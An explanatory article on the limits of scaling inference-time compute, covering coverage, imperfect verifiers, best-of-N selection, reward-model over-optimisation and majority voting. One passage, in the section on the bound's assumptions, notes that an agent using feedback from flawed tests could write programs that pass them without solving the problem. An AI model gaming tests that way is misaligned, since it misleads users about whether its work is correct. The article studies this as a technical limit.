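# Whether inference-time compute can be scaled indefinitely

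## What inference-time compute is, and three senses of "indefinitely"

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. For years developers kept it small, and the model wrote one answer to each question. Then they found that the same model often does better if it computes for longer, and they quickly increased the amount. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that the reasoning model o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, OpenAI's gold-medal system for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and today's scaffolds (programs that call a model repeatedly on one job) for days or weeks.

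People disagree about whether this can continue indefinitely, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because "indefinitely" can mean several things.

### How a model spends compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are word pieces, and produces its output one token at a time. Each new token takes a pass through the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a standard dense model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, plus a term that grows with the amount of text already in view. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore does some 16 billion operations for every token it writes, whether the question is easy or hard. To do more computation on a hard question, it has to process more tokens, so the usual measure is the token budget, the most tokens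 a model may read and write on one task.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a task on which the model writes a hundred million tokens costs $4,000, plus the charge for the tokens it reads.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines test-time scaling as the use of additional, controllable computation while the model's parameters stay frozen. The extra computation makes no lasting change to the model, so each task starts with the same parameters.

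### Ways to spend more

The simplest method is to run the model on the same prompt many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that the attempts differ. Each complete attempt is a candidate for the final answer. The compute used rises in proportion to the number of candidates, and they can all run in parallel.

A model can also reason for longer within a single attempt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, describes how the model learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and drop failing approaches. Customers can now set the amount of reasoning themselves. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts roughly five or six effort levels for each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

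Refinement means revising or combining earlier attempts instead of starting afresh. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared refinement with independent sampling on competition mathematics, using a model trained specifically to revise. Revision used the compute budget more effectively on easier problems, where the first attempt was already close to correct. Fresh attempts or search worked better on hard problems that needed a different overall strategy.

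Search works on unfinished solutions. In beam search, the system samples several possible first steps, a scoring model rates them, and the system keeps the best few. It then samples several continuations of each and repeats the process until it has complete answers. A variant, lookahead search, runs each option a few steps further before scoring it, which takes more compute. Both methods need a scoring model that can usefully rate unfinished solutions.

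A system can also use compute to check candidate answers. The verifier that judges them can be a test suite for a program, a proof checker for formal mathematics, a trained scoring model, or the model itself rereading its own work. If nothing better is available, the system can return the most common answer among the candidates.

These methods differ in how long the user waits. A chain of reasoning is serial, since each token depends on the ones before it, and Noam Brown points out that waiting time eventually becomes the bottleneck. Parallel attempts finish sooner but use compute less efficiently, because no attempt uses the results of the others.

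Teams of agents are a way to get some of both. An agent here is a model that uses tools, such as a command line and a file editor, over many steps. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The lead split up the work, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log what they had finished. An earlier Anthropic run had taken dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The larger team used a third as many output tokens, which would still cost some $80,000 at list price. It also had a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the first proof, so the difference doesn't measure what the extra agents contributed.

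### Coverage and selection

Suppose that a model solves a certain task in 1% of its attempts, and call that rate p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Raising that chance to 99% takes 459 attempts. If the model is a tenth as likely to succeed on each attempt, it needs about ten times as many attempts.

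| Attempts (k) | At least one success, p = 1% | At least one success, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 459 | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 4,603 | over 99.999% | 99.0% |

Coverage, also written pass@k, extends this to a set of tasks. It is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* describes it as the fraction of problems solved, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) calls it an average success rate, because k attempts at a problem will usually succeed with some probability rather than always or never.

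Coverage has to be calculated for each task before averaging. If p is 2% for one task and 0% for another, average coverage after 100 attempts is 43% and can never exceed 50%. Using the average p of 1% would wrongly give 63% after 100 attempts.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn that putting a measured success rate p into the formula gives a biased estimate. They ran 200 attempts per problem, counted the correct ones, and worked out the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the 200 would include at least one correct attempt. This has become a standard way to estimate pass@k.

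Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, even if no one can tell which one. Selection means choosing the one answer to return. Chen and colleagues measured the difference using an early code-writing model called Codex. A version of the model solved 37.7% of their programming problems in one try, and at least one of 100 tries passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. When the system had to pick one of the 100 without running the tests, it chose the program the model gave the highest average probability, and was right on 44.5%. This was about seven points better than a single try, while coverage rose by about forty.

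OpenAI's o1 announcement contains a similar comparison, from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. A version of o1 generated many programs for each problem and could submit 50. It scored 213 points when it chose the 50 using tests and a learned score, and would have averaged 156 if it had chosen them at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection of its own, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. In that case the contest's grader did the selecting, and most real tasks have no such grader.

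A claim about unlimited coverage means little on its own. Brown and colleagues observe that any model that gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero will reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Random typing would also reach it, so the practical questions are how many attempts it takes and whether anything can recognise the right one.

### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

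Much of the argument about inference-time compute relies on charts that plot accuracy against compute. The best-known example came with o1 in September 2024, when OpenAI published two plots of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with training compute in one plot and with test-time compute in the other. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes the "intense speculation" that followed about whether larger inference budgets would replace larger training runs as the main driver of progress.

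The vertical axis of those plots was pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt. With one attempt there is nothing to select, so the gain came from longer thinking, and the score was one a user would get. The horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means log-linear returns, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. If a system gains 20 points per tenfold increase, reaching 60% takes ten times the compute needed for 40%, and reaching 80% takes a hundred times. On a linear axis, the same results rise steeply at first and then slowly, which makes it easier to see that each gain takes ten times as much added compute as the last.

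These straight lines cannot continue forever, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The table above shows the full shape for a single task. At p = 1%, the success rate is about 1% with 1 attempt, 10% with 10, 63% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. Plotted on a logarithmic axis, these points form an S-curve, flat at both ends and steep in between. A benchmark mixes tasks with very different values of p, which can stretch the steep part over many tenfold increases in attempts until it looks like a line (Brown and colleagues fit it with a form of power law). So a bend at the top of a chart may show only that the benchmark has few unsolved tasks left, and a flat stretch at the bottom can come just before a steep rise.

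### What "indefinitely" can mean

When asking whether the curve ever flattens, it helps to distinguish a plateau from a ceiling. A plateau is an observed stretch in which more compute brings no measurable gain. A ceiling is a limit that a given system cannot pass at any budget. Nobody can observe a ceiling directly, since every experiment stops at some budget, so showing that one exists requires an argument for why the next tenfold increase in compute would also bring no gain.

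Another sense is whether the gains stay large enough to matter, since they can continue forever and still become too small to be useful. Suppose the earlier task with p = 1% has a perfect verifier, and each attempt generates 100,000 output tokens, which cost $4 at Anthropic's price. Reaching a 99% chance of success costs about $1,840, and reaching 99.9% costs another $916. Further attempts keep raising the chance, but by no more than 0.1 percentage points in total. The value of such small gains depends on the use. They hardly matter on an exam, but in a job of a thousand steps that must all go right, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of success from almost zero to more than one in three.

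Scaling also depends on whether anyone can pay for it. Suppose p is one in a million and everything else is as before. The curve has the same shape, and more attempts still raise the chance of success from practically zero to near certainty, but a 99% chance now takes 4.6 million attempts and costs about $18 million. That is too much for a homework problem, but it may be worth paying for a new life-saving drug, an example Noam Brown uses in the same slides. The answer also depends on current prices, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) stresses that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

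The question is also ambiguous about which systems a limit would apply to. The claim that one fixed model, with a fixed method and verifier, has a ceiling is much weaker than the claim that all future models share one. If each generation's ceiling is higher than the last, every system could have a ceiling without there being a level that no system can exceed.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, uses the term "compute extrapolation" for continued improvement at budgets well beyond those of training, and offers a way to measure it for a single trained model. N is the per-task compute below which 99% of the model's training compute was spent. The test is how far performance keeps improving as the budget rises past N. If improvement stops at 20 times N, the model has an extrapolation ceiling of 20. (This "ceiling" is an amount of compute, while elsewhere the word means a level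 of performance.) A second number, the slope, compares the gains beyond N with those expected from the earlier trend. Tillman expects both numbers to rise in later models as developers get better at managing long contexts and teams of agents.

Three positions run through the debate:

- Saturation: gains must level off, because verifiers err, candidates repeat one another and attempts share mistakes.
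- Continued scaling: longer reasoning, better scaffolds and teams of agents keep moving the plateaus outward, and there is room to go much further.
- Cost as the limit: performance keeps rising, but each step needs so much more compute than the last that spending stops before the curve does.

These positions conflict less often than their slogans suggest. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for saturation by bounding one procedure, which draws new attempts from a given model until an imperfect verifier accepts one. Noam Brown's 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, concerns what happens as models and methods change, so both could be right. Toby Ord, whose view Epoch AI describes and disputes, treats inference as a lasting economic burden, and that could be true whichever side is right about how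 performance scales.

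## The case for saturation: imperfect verifiers

Stroebl and colleagues argue that resampling until a verifier accepts an answer can stop too early, because the verifier may accept a wrong answer (a false positive) before the model produces a right one. This undercuts the method that looks most able to scale without limit, since a model with any chance of success will eventually get an answer right. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes without making the accepted answer more likely to be right.

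### Deriving the bound

Suppose that each attempt at a task is right with probability p. The verifier accepts every right answer, and it also accepts a wrong one with probability f, its false-positive rate. An attempt can then end in one of three ways:

- right and accepted, with probability p
- wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − p)f
- wrong and rejected, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f), in which case the system tries again.

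After a rejection the next attempt has the same odds as the last one. So the chance that the returned answer is right equals the share of right answers among all those the verifier would accept:

accuracy = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. A verifier with f = 1% catches 99 of every 100 wrong answers. If the model is right 20% of the time, accuracy is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 96%. If the model is right 1% of the time, accuracy is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099), or about 50%. The verifier is equally good in both cases, but there are 99 wrong answers for every right one in the second case, compared with four in the first.

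These figures are for an unlimited budget. With a limited one, the verifier may accept no answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the success rate after N attempts is the bound multiplied by the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one answer. For p = 1% and f = 1%, this gives the following:

| Attempts | Coverage | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
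|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% | 43.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50.3% | 49.7% | under 0.1% |

With ten attempts, the system finds almost as many right answers as it would with a perfect verifier. Iyengar proves that the shortfall is at most N times f, so an experiment with few attempts can easily miss the ceiling.

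To get 99% accuracy on a task with p = 1%, the verifier would need a false-positive rate of about one in ten thousand. Verifiers in common use have much higher rates. On one set of programming problems, Iyengar found that the standard tests accepted between 1.5% and 31% of wrong programs, depending on which model wrote the programs. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a language-model judge picked at random from eight accepted 51% of wrong answers and 93% of right ones. With those error rates on a task with p = 1%, fewer than 2% of the answers a judge accepted would be right.

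A pass after a long run of failures therefore deserves suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) estimates that, when right answers are rare, the chance that such a pass is false is roughly f times the number of attempts it took. With f = 0.1%, a first pass is wrong about 10% of the time after 100 attempts and about half the time after 500. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers to mathematics problems for that study found more false positives where the model had needed more attempts. Language models doing the same recheck missed some of these false positives.

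*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more general setting. It splits a system's shortfall into a sampling error, which disappears as N grows, and a verification error, which remains.

### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on programming, where the usual verifier is a set of unit tests that run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. They used two benchmarks of short problems, MBPP and HumanEval, the latter of which Chen and colleagues had used to measure Codex. Other researchers had already written extended versions of both with many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and treated the extended tests as the standard for whether a program was correct.

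The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and included the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families. Each wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. Most of the false positives had ordinary bugs. In one problem, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and one program also converted every number to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

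Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were correct rose almost linearly with the model's single-attempt accuracy. For several weaker models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Those models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o at any budget, because even if they produced a passing program for every problem, too many of those programs would be wrong. The researchers measured directly how often accepted programs were correct, so this argument for a strict ceiling doesn't depend on extrapolating a curve.

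Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 retained HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 in MBPP, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. The estimate is also uncertain for the weakest models. Command Light wrote 1,000 programs per HumanEval problem, but for a substantial fraction of the problems none passed, so nobody knows how often its accepted answers to those would be correct. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment is better evidence that a ceiling exists than of how high it is for current systems.

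Iyengar later reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. The tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose for illustration that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With Iyengar's values of f, the formula gives 88% accuracy among accepted programs for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model's accuracy is still higher because it makes so few mistakes, even though the tests miss them about twenty times as often.

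So f depends on the model as well as the verifier. A better model raises the ceiling, but by less than the formula predicts with f held fixed. In the example, the strong model would reach 99.8% if the tests caught its mistakes as often as they catch the weak model's. A plausible reason they catch fewer is that a capable model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs, which short test suites tend to leave out.

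### When wrong answers carry a cost

In the table above, extra attempts add less and less to the chance of getting a right answer, but they never reduce it. However, they also produce wrong answers where there would otherwise have been no answer. If a wrong answer is worse than none, as a program with a hidden bug may be, extra attempts can reduce the overall benefit.

Stroebl and colleagues calculated the average reward on HumanEval for each number of attempts up to 200. A correct program scored 1, returning nothing scored 0, and a false positive carried a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They treated compute as free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

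Later attempts are worse than earlier ones, even though each is a fresh draw, because tasks differ in difficulty and a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. In a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of all wrong programs, so an accepted program is wrong about 4% of the time on an easy task and 63% of the time on a hard one. The chance that a given task is hard rises from 42% before the first attempt to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a third attempt does more harm than good on average, and the system should stop at two.

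If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only when an accepted answer would be right with probability above c / (1 + c). That is 50% for c = 1 and 80% for c = 4. The best number of attempts therefore depends heavily on c, and Stroebl and colleagues don't claim to know its value for any real use. They also found that for some models, including the Code Llama family, false positives increased only slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit on attempts was much higher when wrong answers did little harm. They could not explain the difference between models.

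### What a noisy score leaves of best-of-N

Many tasks have no test that an answer can pass or fail. For these, a system can rate each candidate answer with a learned score and return the highest-rated one, a method called best-of-N. The score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer.

Even with a perfect score, best-of-N improves slowly as N grows. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 answers has an expected quality of about 2.51, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85, so a hundred times as many answers adds only about 1.3 standard deviations. Expected quality keeps rising without limit, but only roughly in proportion to the square root of log N.

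Now suppose that the score is true quality plus an independent error. The answer with the top score is partly a good answer and partly a lucky one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show how the two divide when both are normally distributed. If the variance of quality is Var(X) and that of the error is Var(Z), the expected quality of an answer is its score, measured from the average, multiplied by

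Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the error varies as much as quality does, this share is one half. The highest-scoring of 100 samples then has an expected score of 3.5, because scores vary more than quality alone, and an expected quality of 1.8. That is 71% of the quality expected from selecting with an error-free score, and the percentage is the same for every N. Normally distributed errors therefore make best-of-N less efficient but don't limit the quality it can reach.

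Errors can remove the gain altogether if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves this for errors that are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the required score rises, the expected quality of the answers that reach it falls back to the average for all answers, because an extremely high score almost always comes from an enormous error.

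A score could be perfect except that one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault and gets hundreds or thousands of extra points, whatever its quality. Once such an answer is in the pool, the system would pick it.

| Answers (N) | Quality of pick, perfect score | Quality of pick, normal error as variable as quality | Quality of pick, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
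| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

With 100 answers, the faulty score performs almost as well as the perfect one and better than the one with normal errors, but with 100,000 it is worthless. The fault is so rare that checking the score on typical answers would probably miss it.

Best-of-N depends on how reliable the highest scores are. Iyengar proves that, as N grows, accuracy approaches the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are right. That share can differ a lot between subjects. Choosing answers by a score that combined many weak verifiers gave right answers on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, with between 4 and 64 candidates. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same method was right on about 43%, slightly worse than filtering candidates with a single call to a language-model judge.

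### Over-optimised reward models

The 2022 work by Gao and colleagues remains the standard measurement of what happens when a system selects answers too aggressively by a trained model's score. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled about 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then picked answers using a small model's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

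As n increased, the gold score of the chosen answer rose, reached a peak and often fell. The curve fitted the formula

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The quantity d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. For best-of-n, it is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly: from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000. The αd part is the familiar growth with the square root of log n. The βd² part is the damage, and the score peaks when d reaches α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

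The calculation above shows that normally distributed error can't explain a fall. Their main explanation is that heavy selection finds answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. Larger reward models had a smaller β and a higher peak, and more training data helped too.

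One of their examples shows both the effect and a weakness of the method. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the system returned "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers and a description of a tornado as the best of 100. The small model scored the tornado much higher than the sponge, and the gold model scored it much lower. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. The gold model is an imperfect judge too, so the experiment measures how far one model's scores drift from another's. The drift from what people want could be larger or smaller.

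Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the set-up with newer models and asked how the limit depends on training data. They found that the achievable gain grows with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the score and K is the square of d, or about ln N − 1 for best-of-N. More answers help until N is of the same order as the number of comparisons that bear on the question. After that, only more comparisons raise the limit, and they do so very slowly. Doubling the maximum gain would mean raising M to its fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

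This bound closely fitted the results of experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Its proof is unrealistically pessimistic because it assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about any third one. Real reward models generalise from the answers they have seen, so a score that captured some general feature of good answers could in principle do better than the bound allows. The close fit suggests that the reward models in the experiments didn't beat it by much.

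### A remedy that stops the decline

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, set out to learn whether the decline is inevitable. They bound the gap between the answer that best-of-N returns and a good reference answer. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the bound is

C/N + √(N·ε²).

C is large when the model rarely writes answers as good as the reference. ε² is the score's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers. The first term shrinks with more attempts because good answers become more likely to appear. The second term grows because picking the top score out of N can make a rare answer up to N times as likely to be returned. Suppose the score is off by one point on one answer in 10,000 and exact on the rest. Then ε² is 0.0001, but at N = 10,000 the second term reaches one point. Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss grows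 this way on some problems, so the second term isn't just an artefact of the analysis.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N answers and uses their scores to compute a threshold. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability that rises with how far its score exceeds the threshold, and returns the first it accepts rather than always the top-scoring one. A caution setting, β (unrelated to the β of Gao and colleagues), limits how much more likely any single answer can become, so a rare answer with an inflated score can no longer win every time.

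With β fixed, the guaranteed accuracy doesn't fall as N grows, but levels off at a value that depends on C and ε. The paper proves that, up to a constant factor, no method that uses only the samples, their probabilities and their scores can guarantee more. The remedy is therefore consistent with the case for saturation, since accuracy still plateaus once the decline is prevented.

The experiments suggest that the quality of the score matters more than the method of selection. Huang and colleagues tested the small model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics problems with N set to 8,192. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the remedy raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% even at this large N, and the remedy raised it by 12.4%. These results somewhat favor the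 remedy because they use the best value of β, which a user would have to find by trial.

### What the bound assumes

The false-positive bound is a piece of arithmetic, and nobody disputes it. The dispute is over how many real systems meet its conditions.

Stroebl and colleagues limit their argument to verifiers that make mistakes. A proof checker for formal mathematics accepts no invalid proofs, so f is zero and the bound is 100%.

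The bound also holds only if the verifier stays the same as the budget grows. If a system could add a second check that also passed 1% of wrong answers, but made its mistakes independently of the first, f would drop to 0.01% and the bound for p = 1% would rise from 50% to 99%. Whether extra compute can provide such independent checks is a separate question.

Another assumption is that attempts are independent, each with the same chance of success. This favors resampling, because if a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, later attempts add less than the formula implies and the system may never reach the bound.

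The most important assumption for today's agents is that the system learns nothing from failure. An agent that reads the error message from a failed test may do better on its next try. If this raised p from 1% to 20% while f stayed at 1%, the bound would rise from 50% to 96%. But the feedback comes from the same flawed tests, and a model could use it to write a program that passes them without solving the problem, which would raise f as well. Stroebl and colleagues raise the same worry about models trained against imperfect verifiers. They did not test refinement, or methods that make attempts more varied, so their experiments don't show which effect is larger.

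## The case for saturation: repeated answers and shared mistakes

When a question has no test suite or proof checker, a system can choose the most common answer from many attempts. This method is known as self-consistency or majority voting, though the winning answer doesn't need an outright majority. It assumes that right answers agree, while an unsure model's mistakes tend to vary between attempts. But a model can also repeat the same mistake, in which case extra attempts make the result of the vote more certain without making it more accurate.

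### What a vote converges to

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives other wrong answers, no two alike, the remaining 30%. The chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. But as the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the repeated wrong answer wins the vote with about 40%.

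| Attempts | At least one is right | The vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

At ten attempts, the vote does slightly better than a single attempt because it discards the scattered errors. With more attempts it gets worse, so anyone who stopped the experiment at ten would wrongly conclude that adding attempts keeps helping.

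If the right answer instead appeared in 40% of attempts and the repeated mistake in 30%, the vote's accuracy would approach 100%, even though most attempts would be wrong. With enough attempts, voting almost always picks the most common answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Except for exact ties, then, voting accuracy on each problem goes to 100% or to zero. Over a whole benchmark, it converges to the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this from the law of large numbers in *When More Sampling Hurts* and call this share the modal ceiling. Strictly, it is a limit rather than a ceiling, because accuracy can exceed it at small budgets, as in the table.

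How much the wrong answers agree can matter more than how many there are. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) considers a vote among nine answers drawn at random from a pool of 8 right and 12 wrong ones. It calculates that the vote is right 20.5% of the time if the wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

### Where voting has levelled off

Bay and Yearick measured the limit using answers other researchers had released from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model that attempted each MATH-500 problem 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, reached 88%, while voting levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts. Voting therefore added about 18 points, but on another 43% of the problems it chose a wrong answer even though at least one attempt was right.

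The 256 answers to a typical problem were equivalent to only about thirteen distinct ones. This effective number is one divided by the chance that two attempts give the same answer (1/(0.09 + 0.16), or 4, in the example above). The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the 45% came from problems where right answers were a minority but the wrong ones were scattered.

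Bay and Yearick suggest drawing about as many attempts as the effective number of answers, since the vote has mostly settled by then. That works poorly when the two leading answers are almost equally common, because the number of attempts a vote needs to settle depends mainly on the gap between them. In the example, the effective number is 4, yet after 100 attempts the vote still picks the right answer 11% of the time.

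Larger models show the same gap between voting and coverage. Iyengar reports that voting stalls near 43% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, where coverage reaches 98%. On the easier school problems of GSM8K, Bay and Yearick found that voting raised the same model's accuracy from 77% with one attempt to 87%, while coverage was 100%. Voting raised the 70-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 93% to 97%. The limit on voting depends on the model and the set of problems, and it is higher for stronger models.

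Voting can also raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer each of the 198 four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered accuracy on 66% of the questions. The averages rose because the gains were larger than the losses. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 20 points on a question that a model gets right 20% of the time, but can raise it by up to 60 points on one that the model gets right 40% of the time.

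A system that voted only on the questions where voting helps could keep the gains and avoid the losses. Qwen would have scored 48.6% with the best number of votes chosen for each question in hindsight, although Bahuguna estimates that part of this comes from fitting to chance. Two signals that take little compute, the agreement among a few early answers and the model's uncertainty over its next token, captured almost none of the possible gain. Even when at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the agreed answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's results are weaker evidence, since guessing alone would score 25%.

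These models don't reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the effect of reasoning on two Qwen3 models that can each answer with or without a chain of reasoning. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to a problem matched rose from 38% to 51%.

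That would make voting less useful, but reasoning also made the models wrong less often. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight attempts were right fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting over eight attempts removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, both for models that reasoned and for models that didn't. So longer reasoning can raise the limit on accuracy by changing which answer is most common, while extra votes can only bring accuracy closer to the model's existing limit. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by various measures of the model's confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote.

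### The effective number of samples

Another limit that often comes up in this debate is how much information correlated attempts contain. It is easy to confuse with the limit on voting.

Pick a problem at random from a benchmark and attempt it n times, scoring each attempt 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let s be the average chance of success. Each score then has variance s(1 − s). Let ρ be the correlation between two attempts at the same problem, so that each pair has covariance ρs(1 − s). There are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and adding them gives the variance of the number of successes:

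ns(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the fraction that succeed. For m independent attempts that variance would be s(1 − s)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent attempts that n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, ten attempts are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2, and no number of attempts is worth more than 10. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction, because people in one household tend to give similar answers.

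In Bay and Yearick's paper, this limit applies to how precisely a set of attempts can estimate a benchmark average, not to selection among the attempts. Bay and Yearick found values of ρ between 0.41 and 0.61 in the attempts that Brown and colleagues had released, so ten thousand attempts at one problem give about as much information about the benchmark average as one attempt at each of two problems. The correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems, since two attempts at an easy problem both tend to succeed. Testing the model on more problems makes the estimate more precise.

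On a single problem, by contrast, the model's success rate barely changed across the five separate runs that produced the MATH-500 data. Bay and Yearick put the correlation from this variation at about 0.0007, too small to explain why voting stalled at 45%. Voting stalled because even independent attempts kept producing the same few answers.

### Different models, same mistakes

If one model repeats its mistakes, a natural step is to ask several models. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, and the voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

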